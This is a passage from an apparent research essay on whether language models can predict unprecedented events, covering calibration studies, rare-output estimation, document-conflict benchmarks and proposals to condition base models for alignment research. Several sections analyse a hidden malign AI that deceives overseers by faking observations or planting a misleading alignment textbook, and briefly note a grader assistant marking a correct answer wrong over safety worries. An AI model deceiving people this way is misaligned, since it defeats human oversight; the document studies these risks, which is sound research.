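Larger models did no better. Gemma 2 9B had the lowest score, 17 per cent, while the older and smaller Gemma 7B scored 41 per cent. Michaelov and colleagues also tested ten sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training. Scores on the easier comparisons rose during training, but scores on the hardest one stayed at or below chance.

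A base model predicts text, so a wrong ranking here isn't necessarily a mistake about the world. People rarely write either sentence, and careless or figurative mentions of a medication discovering a cure might be more common than sentences about a guest doing so. The experimenters who wrote the English sentences tried to avoid figurative readings, but nobody knows the true frequencies. The differences between rows are harder to explain this way. A stamp and a medication are equally incapable of discovering a cure, yet replacing one with the other lowered every model's score. The models seem to rely partly on which words belong together, a shortcut that works for most text but fails when something unexpected happens.

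The experiment covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing acts like a person. Still, it suggests some caution about the alien signal. Much writing about radio telescopes mentions aliens, so "civilisation" fits the report well. A base model might assign a higher probability to a civilisation than to a faulty vending machine as the signal's source, only because vending machines seldom come up in astronomy. Comparing the civilisation with a pulsar avoids this problem, since pulsars are also a common topic in astronomy.

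### How far off the small probabilities are

A ranking doesn't show the size of an error, and nobody knows the true probabilities of real English sentences. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, therefore created an artificial language in which they could compute the true probability of any sentence. They trained GPT-2, an early transformer design from OpenAI, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated the trained model's output as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

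The new models gave these sentences too little probability on average. On a logarithmic scale, any imperfect model underestimates its source's texts on average, because KL divergence is never negative. But the error was also larger for rarer sentences, which the mathematics doesn't require. Training on up to 30 million sentences reduced the error at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

The model assigned much of the missing probability to nonsensical sentences. LeBrun and colleagues randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens in each test sentence, making up to 30 changes. The model's probabilities were about right after a few changes but much too high after many. In effect, the model had smoothed its probabilities too evenly, leaving too little for rare but sensible sentences.

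Underestimating the probability of a prompt is harmless in itself, but making the same error with a completion is not. If the sensible continuations of a rare report are also rare, the model may give too much probability to nonsensical ones. It is uncertain how far this applies to current models, because the models studied were small and had tiny training sets. However, they also had an easier task than real models do, because another network of the same kind had generated the language they were learning.

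More data may help with rare things only slowly. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) works out the rate for a very simple model that learns only how often each word occurs. The quantity of interest is the chance of producing a word so rare that the model hardly knows it. With m training examples, this chance shrinks in proportion to

m^(1/α − 1),

where α describes how steeply frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. For a collection of programming solutions, α is about 1.5, so a thousand times as much data cuts the chance to a tenth. For ordinary prose it is close to 1. If it is 1.05, a thousand times as much data cuts the chance by only 28 per cent, because a larger corpus keeps introducing new words that appear in it just once. The paper suggests that the same holds for the ideas and events in a text, which is plausible but not something the calculation proves.

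### Estimating what sampling never shows

The probability of one exact text is easy to compute from a model's token probabilities. The probability of a certain kind of output is much harder to find, because the model could express it in countless different ways. Suppose the aliens reply in Latin in one of every billion completions of the signal report. A sample of 65,000 completions would almost certainly contain no Latin, so estimating the probability by counting would give zero.

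Wu and Hilton (2025) studied a small version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings of tokens to transformers with one, two and four layers, and asked how often each model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. By running each model on about four billion strings, they found tokens that ranked first with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tried to estimate those probabilities from only 65,536 runs.

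To estimate how often a model outputs a rare token, Wu and Hilton's best methods used importance sampling, which draws strings from a different distribution that makes the token more common and then corrects for the change. For example, if a string is 10,000 times as probable in the new distribution as in the old one, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of an appearance. Other methods recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary strings, fitted a distribution to it, and estimated how much of that distribution would produce the rare token. These were less accurate, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in them because they don't require finding a string that triggers the token.

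In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that importance sampling often finds no string that triggers the rarest tokens, so it estimates their probability as zero. The strongest of the other methods avoids zeros but tends to guess too high, because it treats parts of the model's internal activity as independent when they aren't. Parulekar and Liu split the event into stages, each of which is easy to estimate. If a tenth of cases reach the first stage, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on, nine stages lead to an event with probability one in a billion. The staged method was more accurate than the high-guessing method in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate in the other. However, it relies on an assumption about how internal activity is distributed, and its estimate will be wrong if that assumption is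 wrong.

Researchers have begun to estimate such probabilities for full-sized models too. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of severe responses from ten open models and some of the leading proprietary ones. Its estimates agree closely with direct counting where counting is feasible. Estimates of much smaller probabilities cannot be checked, and the paper does not claim that they are accurate. The estimates also depend on which prompts the researcher samples from, so they don't describe a model on its own.

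Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied the rare completions themselves in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They prompted TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter base model trained on simple children's stories, with the start of a story about a rhinoceros in a forest. They wanted to find out how often it would write something very hard to read, as measured by a standard readability index based on word and sentence length.

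Researchers searched for hard-to-read completions by repeatedly cutting a completion at a random point, having the model rewrite the rest, and keeping or discarding the new version by a rule that favoured harder text. They then corrected for the rule to recover the original probabilities. None of the 4.2 million completions they generated without this search was harder to read than the training stories. The search found completions well beyond that range, orders of magnitude less probable than counting ordinary samples could detect.

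Many of the hardest completions were extremely repetitive. In one, the rhinoceros has a friend called "Trurururu", and the story soon becomes the syllable "ru" repeated over and over. The search partly explains this, because the index rewards long words and repeating a syllable is an easy way to make one. But it doesn't explain why the model gave a high probability to strings that no person would write. Dorman and colleagues conclude that, outside the range of its training data, the model falls back on basic patterns that favour repetition. This is the clearest sign of inductive bias in these studies. A model learns from ordinary stories that a word which has just appeared is likely to appear again, and here it applied that pattern where no data could correct it.

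A larger model has better patterns to fall back on, so it probably wouldn't continue the signal report with a repeated syllable. If it instead followed the usual course of a science story, the text would be readable and the problem much harder to notice.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

Most studies of prompts that contradict a model's knowledge use assistant models, which developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Their answers therefore depend on that later training as well as on what the models learned from predicting text.

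Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, collected nearly 1,300 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, and paired each with a document that contained the answer. They then changed the answers in the documents, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving dates by up to a century, and replacing names with ones that ranged from similar to absurd. Six assistants answered each question first without the document and then with it.

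| Assistant | Gave the document's wrong answer when its own had been right (%) | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 4 |
| Llama 3 | 53 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40 | 5 |
| Claude Opus | 31 | 4 |

These assistants are now several generations old, but the more lasting result is that they followed the document less often when its claim was more extreme or when they had given their own answer a high probability. For example, GPT-4o answered without a document that the maximum daily dose of a certain drug was 20 mg. It changed its answer to match the document when the document gave the correct dose of 30 mg or an incorrect 45 mg, but answered 20 mg again when the document gave 300 mg. The pattern was not perfectly regular, since GPT-4o also rejected 12 mg, which is closer to 20 mg than 45 mg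 is.

A careful reader would behave in much the same way. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the dose is 45 mg and a 0.01 per cent chance that it is 300 mg, that 99 per cent of documents give the right dose, and that any particular wrong dose appears in one document in a thousand. The reader should be about 98 per cent sure of the dose after reading a document that gives 45 mg, but only 9 per cent sure after reading one that gives 300 mg, because a misprint is then the more likely explanation.

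Two published examples suggest that GPT-4o treated some documents as misprints. Without a document, it said that a man named Ivan Rybovalov was born in Kharkiv. The original document gave his birthplace as Simferopol, which Wu and colleagues changed to "Simpsonsopolis". Given the altered document, GPT-4o answered Simferopol. It also named the wrong tennis player without a document, but gave the correct name, Sandy Gumulya, after seeing a document about "Sandy Bubbleyumya". In both cases, it seems to have worked out the original wording, although the rest of the passage may have made the answer clear.

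Whether an assistant should follow a document depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave assistants the same passages with different instructions. They found questions that each assistant answered consistently, then wrote or collected passages that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if an assistant attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a rolling boulder, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party.

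When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was told to ignore a passage and use its own knowledge, it was right 89.2 per cent of the time if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8 per cent if the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7 per cent if the contradiction was plausible. Absurdity made a contradictory passage easier to ignore, but also harder to follow. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 did about 31 percentage points worse with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its knowledge. Five smaller open models also did worse on both tasks when the passage contradicted their knowledge.

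The plausible passages came from existing datasets, while GPT-4o wrote the absurd ones, so some of the effect could come from GPT-4o's style rather than implausibility. But the result agrees with *ClashEval*, which used different questions, different models and much smaller changes to the text.

When the task was to follow the passage, repeating it several times helped the assistants about as much as adding an explanation of why it was right, and sometimes more, even though repetition gives a careful reader no new information. Stating five times that an alien signal has been confirmed could therefore lead an assistant to take the claim more seriously than the evidence justifies.

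Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge whether a response matched a given correct answer, which was only that people can treat a toothache at home. The response said this, but it also repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked the response wrong on the grounds that the advice was dangerous. Developers train assistants to avoid harmful advice, so this looks like an effect of later training rather than a judgement that the passage was improbable.

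Newer assistants almost always follow a single false sentence if nothing else in the prompt opposes it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a sentence with a wrong answer of the right type, such as another director for a film, before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong answer 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent. The figures fell to 85.1 and 84.0 per cent when the assistant had already answered the question on its own, correctly or not, and then saw the sentence as a new source that disagreed.

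In that second condition, the assistants held on to well-known facts more often than obscure ones. For each increase by a factor of about 2.7 in the number of people looking up the subject on Wikipedia, the odds of an assistant switching to the false answer fell by 31 to 40 per cent. In the first condition, fame made little difference for four of the five assistants. The wording of the task mattered more than the condition or the subject's fame. When the prompt told the assistants to use their own knowledge, they gave the false answer between 6 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

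If someone writes that a certain person directed a film and then asks who directed it, the most natural reading is that they want the name they just supplied, so the figure of 99 per cent does not show that models are credulous. A base model would probably complete the text the same way, since documents that state a fact and then ask about it usually go on to repeat it. Jeripity Venkata uses a similar distinction to explain why earlier studies disagreed. In one, models ignored the document about 47 per cent of the time, but the researchers had only swapped one name for another in an existing passage, which left clues that something was wrong. In another, models followed newly written passages about 96 per cent of the time, because coherent text contains fewer signs of error.

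For the signal report, these results mean that an assistant's answer depends heavily on how the user asks. If the user pastes in the report and asks how many telescopes confirmed the signal, the assistant will almost certainly give the number in the report. If the user asks whether anyone has found extraterrestrial life, the assistant may well rely on what it learned in training. Neither answer shows what the assistant would predict if the detection were real. It can read a number from the report without predicting what governments or the public would do next.

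### Judging whether a report is genuine

A user can also ask a model directly whether a text is authentic. When Hubinger and colleagues did this in informal tests, GPT-3.5 often rejected newspaper excerpts dated after 2022. They used text-davinci-002, which was not a base model.

If all of a model's training text dates from before 2022, every article in it with a later date is fiction, a forecast or a mistake, so a later date is good evidence that an article is not a genuine report. A model that had learned this would treat the dates 2050 and 2100 as equally suspect, but text-davinci-002 did not always do so. It also classified an article about the Democrats' success in the midterm elections as genuine when the date was in an odd-numbered year, although the United States holds midterms only in even-numbered years. The rejections are consistent with the model treating future dates as a sign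 of fiction, but the inconsistencies suggest that whatever it had learned about dates was unreliable.

Hubinger and colleagues were unsure how language models treat prompts set in the future. They had noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the present even when they asked for a text from the future. They had also once thought that adding a future date to a prompt improved the model's answer, but after more tests they decided that this effect wasn't clearly real and removed the example.

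*ClashEval* tested assistants on documents that included Associated Press stories from March 2024, which the researchers chose because the assistants couldn't properly answer questions about them from training. Across all six subjects, when the document was right, the assistants kept their own wrong answer at most 7 per cent of the time. So they had little trouble using new information when answering from a document, whereas GPT-3.5 often rejected new information when asked to judge whether it was genuine.

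The two results are compatible because someone can report accurately what a newspaper article contains and still think it is a hoax. A chatbot that dismisses real news from after its training is judging whether the report is true. It is at a disadvantage because the event is improbable given everything it learned, whereas fakes, jokes and tests are common. Later training can add to its doubt if it rewards correcting false claims. The chatbot's reply alone doesn't show how much of the doubt comes from each source.

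Hubinger and colleagues also prompted text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model, with a title that announced something unprecedented, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that there was no single solution and listed some general considerations. Hubinger and colleagues had the impression that davinci, an OpenAI base model without text-davinci-003's further training, didn't predict a real solution either, though its output was often too repetitive to use. This was probably a good prediction, because no such solution existed and a document with that title was far more likely to be an overview or an exaggeration than a real solution.

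They then added the words "ARC Technical Report" before the title, after the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton work. This time, text-davinci-003 wrote an introduction promising "a full solution to the AI alignment problem". They tried each prompt only once, so the difference could be due to the prompt's wording. Even if the named source caused it, the model may have become more likely to describe a world in which researchers had solved the problem, or only more likely to write a report claiming they had, and the introduction would look the same in either case.

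## Using base models to simulate unprecedented situations

The prompt that announced "a full solution to the AI alignment problem" was a small test of a much larger plan. If a base model could accurately predict what would follow an event that has never happened, people could learn from situations they will never see. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example of a prompt introducing the last public broadcast before an asteroid hits Earth. A powerful enough predictor would predict how society would change before the impact and when communications would fail, and generate a broadcast consistent with both.

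The most ambitious version uses the model to produce research. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn describes a "patient research" prompt, set in a world that bans work on more capable machine learning in the year 2000. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances, and humanity spends 2 per cent of its GDP on the alignment problem. This continues for 2,000 years. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook on how to align AI systems more capable than any human, with proofs that the methods work. Over the next century, proof-checking machines and independent researchers confirm it. The prompt ends just before the textbook's first page, so the model continues by writing the textbook.

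The ban is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI before the textbook is finished, and the century of checking is meant to rule out an incorrect textbook. In case 2,000 years is too short or 2 per cent too little, Jermyn suggests generating several textbooks from slightly different histories, comparing them, and running their proofs through real proof checkers.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues built a research programme around this idea. They advise against prompting a predictor to simulate an AI assistant, because the AI it predicts might be unsafe. They suggest instead having it predict people doing difficult work in a world without powerful AI. This is appealing partly because a predictor describes the most likely way for a condition to come true, which is usually mundane. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example of a prompt about someone who wants a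 lot of paperclips. A predictor describes a trip to the shop, whereas a system built to maximise paperclips might do something drastic.

One reader of Jermyn's post objected that simulating two thousand years would take far too much computation, and that if the history only sets the scene for the textbook, the prompt is no safer than asking for the textbook directly. Jermyn replied that he only meant the model would predict observations as if from a simulation, using a good understanding of how people think but not tracking individual cells. This addresses the computation objection but doesn't explain how a model that skips the two thousand years would know what the researchers discovered in them.

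Jermyn acknowledges that "the robustness of the generative model to conditioning does a lot of work here," and he expects most of these uses to become much less plausible if the model doesn't stay accurate after every prompt. A low training loss doesn't guarantee this accuracy, since the ε/P(b) bound allows almost any completion after a prompt this rare. Jermyn's post therefore starts by assuming that the learned conditional is correct, and most of the argument that followed it is about whether a correct conditional would describe the world the user wanted.

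### When a hidden AI is the likelier author

An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, and from a computer by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to show that asking a predictor for better work can make it more likely to attribute the work to an AI. They worry about a malign AI, meaning one that pursues its own aims and deceives people to achieve them. Such an AI might foresee that people would ask predictors for alignment textbooks, and arrange for its own world to contain a misleading one. The predictor could give bad advice even if it were less capable than the AI it was imitating, as would a person doing their best to write what a malign AI would write.

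One precaution is to also condition on events that make powerful AI unlikely, such as a disaster that destroys the chip factories or a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. But a prompt can only supply observations, which an AI that already exists in secret could fake. Conditioning on future events therefore can't reduce the risk below the probability the model assigns to such an AI existing today.

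Let q be that probability, and let p be the probability that the observation in the prompt would come about honestly. If the AI would be certain to fake the observation, the share of the model's predictions in which the AI is responsible is about

q / (q + p).

With q = 10⁻⁴, the results are as follows.

| Honest probability of the observation (p) | Share due to a malign AI |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1% |
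| 10⁻⁴ | 50% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99.99% |

(The exact formula multiplies p by 1 − q, which makes no visible difference here.) The argument follows Jaynes's reasoning about telepathy, with a deceiver who can produce any evidence at all. Every detail added to the patient research prompt lowers p and leaves q unchanged. If the model assigns a nuclear war a probability of one in a thousand, adding the war to the prompt divides p by a thousand. The model's estimate is the one that matters, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that it may be far lower than the user's. For a future event, they suggest getting the model's probability first and conditioning on the event only if that probability is high enough.

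Simulation can be the better bet when the condition is probable enough. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* compares carrying out a plan with simulating a world in which it worked. Suppose a research plan has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the chance that a hidden AI would fake its success is 1 per cent. Carrying out the plan gives a 10 per cent chance of a solution. A perfect predictor conditioned on the plan's success would write down a genuine solution 91 per cent of the time, because the condition excludes the failures. The post also calculates that simulation is a worse bet than the alternative if the condition's probability is lower than the odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that some other approach would succeed. If those odds are 1 to 10,000 and 1 to 9, the limit is one in 90,000.

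In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues mention one reply to the floor argument. Given an astonishingly good piece of alignment research, a model might predict a world in which the field is further along than in ours. Suppose the research has a probability of 10⁻⁶ in a world like ours. If there is one chance in a thousand that the field started decades earlier, and one in ten that it would then have produced this research, the research's overall probability p is about 10⁻⁴, and the malign share falls from 99 per cent to about half. This works only if the prediction can depart from the history in the training data. Text up to 2022 contains ample evidence that there was no nuclear war in 2020. If a prompt describes one, a model trained on that text might predict an alternative past, but it might also predict fiction or a manipulated record. A prompt that describes a ban on machine learning in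 2000 raises the same difficulty.

Readers of Jermyn's post had argued about this before the programme appeared. One of them reasoned that a future that is very unlikely given today's world will get more of its probability from other pasts, including ones in which an AI has already taken over. His example was a world that had outlawed simulations. Jermyn thought such a world might have a powerful religion that distrusts computers, and asked why a scheming AI was a more likely explanation than people doing something odd.

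His question exposes the weakest step in the formula. An AI in control of the world could stage many different histories, so the chance that it would stage this one need not be close to 1. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller chance lowers the floor in proportion. With a chance of one in a thousand, the malign share at p = 10⁻⁶ drops from 99 per cent to 9 per cent. For an alignment textbook, near-certainty is at least arguable, because people have said in public that they would ask for one. Why an AI would stage a report of a confirmed alien signal is much less obvious, so novels and hoaxes remain the more important rival explanations for that prompt.

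Another reader pointed out that people can be wrong without being deceived. A newspaper could report that a company has solved alignment when the company has actually made a mistake that nobody noticed. Jermyn fully agreed. The textbook could therefore be useless even if no AI had influenced it.

It is also hard to put numbers into the formula for a real model. All its training documents come from one world, so they provide no data on how often a world hides a malign AI or bans machine learning. The model can only have picked up such probabilities indirectly, from what people have written about politics and technology, and an error in them would barely change its training loss. If q and p are both 10⁻⁴, a hundredfold error in p moves the malign share from 50 per cent to 1 or 99. The floor argument is sound for an ideal predictor with known beliefs, but we can't use it to determine whether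 the risk from an actual base model is large or negligible.

### Simulated people and new shocks

Social scientists already use language models to simulate people, though with more modest aims. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) explains that older forecasting models extrapolate poorly to new policies, and that simulations of individual agents require researchers to write every agent's decision rules by hand. A language model might instead generate the agents' behaviour from what it has learned about how people reason.

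Simulating people with a model can work well on familiar questions. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how adults would judge Canada's national AI strategy, cites an experiment with agents built from interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced those people's answers to a long-running social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But the agents had a great deal of information about each person from the interviews, and the survey had no questions about what anyone would do in an unprecedented situation.

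*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) comes a little closer to an unprecedented situation. One of its tests covers how people say they would change their spending after a future shock to their earnings. Language models often give the most common human answer but vary much less than people do. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes the same concentration on high-probability responses. The missing variation could matter a great deal when simulating the reaction to an alien signal. If 5 per cent of customers rushed to withdraw their savings, a bank might fail, but a simulation in which every customer gives the majority answer would not show the rush.

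Earnings shocks are common, and many people have written about theirs. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tests predictions against real episodes, including tax rebates, changes in unemployment insurance and job losses. Such a test can show whether a model predicts how households respond to a shock that is new to them, but not how well it would predict responses to a shock that is new to everyone.

That gap is awkward because most advice on these simulations is to check them against people. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) argues that base models are a better starting point than assistants for simulations that generate text, but it also says developers should validate synthetic respondents against real population data before anyone bases a decision on them. For an unprecedented event, those data arrive too late. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns of the likely result: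 simulations may fail under counterfactual conditions if researchers mistake plausible behaviour for the right underlying mechanism.

Researchers can at least check whether a simulation gives consistent results when they vary the set-up. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) points out that a reasonable change to the set-up may produce a different pattern across the whole simulated society. If rewording the signal report turns calm into panic, neither result deserves much trust. A result that stays the same under every rewording could still come from a bias that the model applies to all of them.

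*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) examined whether an agency's perceived ideology had made it a target of the mass layoffs that began in the US federal government that year. Experts surveyed after the layoffs began would have known which agencies had lost staff, and this knowledge would have biased their answers. The study therefore used language models, which lacked it, to estimate how people had seen the agencies beforehand. Recovering these earlier opinions is much easier than predicting what the layoffs would lead to.

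### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

To check a prediction about an unprecedented event, we need an event that we know about but the model has never encountered. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget everything after a certain date doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text alone.

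The largest is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured its surprisal on short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from a *New York Times* feature. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found a similar rise in TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on modern text, showed no such rise.

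The rise is good evidence that the later events are new to these models, though some of it must come from unfamiliar names and inventions in the descriptions. More importantly, surprise measures how improbable an event is under the model, while a simulation depends on what the model predicts given that the event happened. A model could assign a very low probability to war in 1914 and still describe the mobilisation quite accurately, or assign the war a high probability and get everything afterwards wrong. Luo and colleagues suggest, as future work, showing such models later events in a prompt to see how they respond.

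The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie predicted a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." It also listed conflicts between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia as possible. These answers are a fair prediction of what a thoughtful writer might have said in 1930, even though the forecast about a world war was wrong.

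Talkie's picture of 2026 is odder. It predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days, although the fastest liners of 1930 were already crossing the Atlantic in about five. Extrapolating from the latest ships in its training data would probably not have doubled the time. Talkie seems instead to have continued an older forecast, of a kind common among Victorian writers. If so, its answer predicts how a text would continue rather than what the future will be like, as it would if a base model continued the signal report as a thriller. However, these answers come from talkie's conversational version, and its makers used Claude models as a judge and a conversation partner in its later training.

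Keeping the future out of the training data is difficult. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a long-running series that a library had filed under the year of its first volume. Such leaks seem rare, since TypewriterLM showed knowledge of at most 0.6 per cent of the later events it was asked about. But its training data could still cover many later events that it can't recall, because even its best version gave both the right year and correct details for only 6.2 per cent of the events before 1913.

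Writing convincingly about a period is also harder for these models than recognising what belongs to it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but commercial models were far ahead when models had to write their own answers, though none was fully persuasive. A simulation is free writing, so a good score on the probability test doesn't guarantee a good simulation.

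### Making the intended world more probable

A model can condition correctly on an unlikely event and still attribute it to fiction, a hoax or a hidden AI. One remedy is to condition on something more probable. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* advises thinking through a plan in detail but conditioning only on the broadest outcome that would be good enough. "Astronomers confirm a signal at some point in the next fifty years" is much more probable than a confirmation yesterday by a named telescope, and the model can fill in which telescope it was. But the details that make an event less probable are often the ones that rule out the text coming from a novel. Time limits involve a similar trade-off. Hubinger and colleagues note that a short period leaves less time for someone to build a dangerous AI, but also makes a great discovery within that period less plausible.

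Splitting a large task across separate prompts can reduce the risk of a malign answer. Take q = 10⁻⁴ again, and suppose a problem has two halves, each with one chance in a hundred of an honest solution within a year. If a single prompt describes both as solved, p is 10⁻⁴ and the malign share is 50 per cent. Two separate prompts, one for each half, carry a risk of about 1 per cent each, or 2 per cent in total, but the user has to combine the answers herself. If she feeds the first answer into the second prompt, that prompt again describes a world with both solutions, and the risk returns to at least 50 per cent. This is why Hubinger and colleagues recommend parallel runs over chained ones. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* allows chaining when a problem needs long, uninterrupted thought.

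The number of runs that can safely be done in parallel is also limited. If each run has a 1 per cent risk of being written by a malign AI, a hundred independent runs will include one such run on average. Extra runs don't add to the risk if the model already assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to such an AI existing. In that case, a malign AI has written either all of the runs or none of them, and the 1 per cent reflects only the user's uncertainty.

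Dates and sources can rule out some rival explanations more easily. If developers labelled training documents with dates and web addresses, as Hubinger and colleagues propose, a user could put a newspaper's address above the signal report. If the labels appeared at random points in the training documents, she could also put the report first, add an empty label after it, and see which address the model fills in. An address for a short-story site would show her that the model classifies the report as fiction before she reads the completion. The developers would have to keep false labels out of the training data, since training on many false labels would make the model give labels less weight. Using a false label in a prompt does no harm in itself, provided the model has learned to predict only its training data.

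Labeling a report to establish where it appeared can steer a model away from simulating the wrong world, and so can splitting the task. But neither method gives the model any evidence about what happens after a confirmed signal.

Developers could go further and change the training data. Hubinger and colleagues propose removing whatever makes the condition look implausible, so that the model is less likely to explain it in some strange way. For the alien signal, that would mean deleting every statement that nobody has detected life elsewhere. The model might still pick up on the gap and learn to predict the filtering. Adding invented news reports of a detection would be easier and would probably make the model treat the signal report as news. But its predictions about governments and crowds would then come from the people who wrote those reports, so the added data would not make the forecast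 more accurate.

The same approach can lower q. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* considers deleting text that makes a manipulative AI seem likely, though this would make the model less capable. Hubinger and colleagues also consider removing everything written by AI systems, so that the model learns to predict only human authors, although a malign AI could persuade a human to write what it wanted. A third option is to train only on text from before powerful AI was a serious possibility, but this can make a model much less capable. Talkie's makers found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained with the same computing power on human transcriptions, or about 70 per cent after some simple cleaning. When they gave models of this kind example programs in Python and asked for new ones, the only correct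 answers were one-line programs and small changes to the examples, so such a model is unlikely to produce an alignment textbook soon.

The last option is to use a less extreme condition. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from most to least probable, testing how good the model's work is under each, and stopping as soon as it no longer improves, since going further adds risk without benefit. Of their remedies, only this one also helps when the data don't determine the conditional, because a less extreme prompt usually has closer precedents. They accept that it rules out anything beyond what a human society could conceivably produce. The policy is sensible for research, where a slightly better result is still useful, but someone who wants to know how people would respond to a confirmed signal gains much less from a good simulation of an unconfirmed one.

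### When the data leave the answer open

If the training data doesn't determine a conditional prediction, the user needs some warning that the completion is a guess. Jermyn's plan to compare several textbooks provides less warning than it appears to, because one model writes them all. Repeated samples show how much that model's predictions vary, but not whether another model, trained just as well on the same data, would predict something else.

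Training several models separately can reveal this, but only when they disagree. The five weather models trained without strong cyclones all made the same mistake about Hurricane Lee. Hubinger and colleagues consider a majority vote over similar runs for a different purpose, to reduce the chance that a malign AI determines the final answer. They add that the vote fails if a single malign output is dangerous in itself, for example because it attacks the computer it runs on.

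Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that turns disagreement into a request for help. It imitates a person, whom they call the demonstrator, and works as follows:

1. Keep a weighted list of theories about how the demonstrator behaves, and update the weights whenever she acts.
2. Rank the theories by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance.
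3. Give each possible action the lowest probability that any of the remaining theories gives it.
4. These probabilities may add up to less than 1. With whatever probability is left over, let the demonstrator choose.

Suppose the learner imitates an astronomer who handles possible signals. The leading theory predicts that she waits for further checks with probability 0.95 and sends a reply with probability 0.05. A second theory makes the same predictions until the first confirmed signal, then gives waiting 0.02 and replying 0.98. The learner takes each action with the lower of the two theories' probabilities and asks the astronomer with whatever probability is left over. Before a confirmation, the lower probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, so nothing is left over. Afterwards they are 0.02 and 0.05, so the learner asks her 93 per cent of the time. An ordinary mixture that gave the second theory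 a weight of one in a million would have kept acting almost exactly as the leading theory predicts. This learner includes the second theory as long as α is below about one in a million.

Cohen and colleagues propose this learner as an answer to their Theorem 1, which shows that an optimiser can exploit the small weight an ordinary imitator leaves on such twins. They sum up the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the true theory is among those the learner keeps, the learner never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any system within a certain KL divergence of the learner is therefore within the same divergence of the demonstrator, and will never do something she would never do.

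Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the learner on a toy problem. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and each choice has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible theories. A client leaves once the recommendations clearly no longer match their tastes. Of the 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 called for a recommendation. The learner asked for help about 487 times on average, so the agent had to make roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

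That is much better than the proven guarantee. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help, taken over all time, is finite, so requests must become rare. But with the toy problem's α of 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights, their upper bound on this sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. They also assume that the true theory is on the list from the start, and concede that this is often unrealistic. The toy problem satisfied this assumption by design, and nothing unprecedented happened in it.

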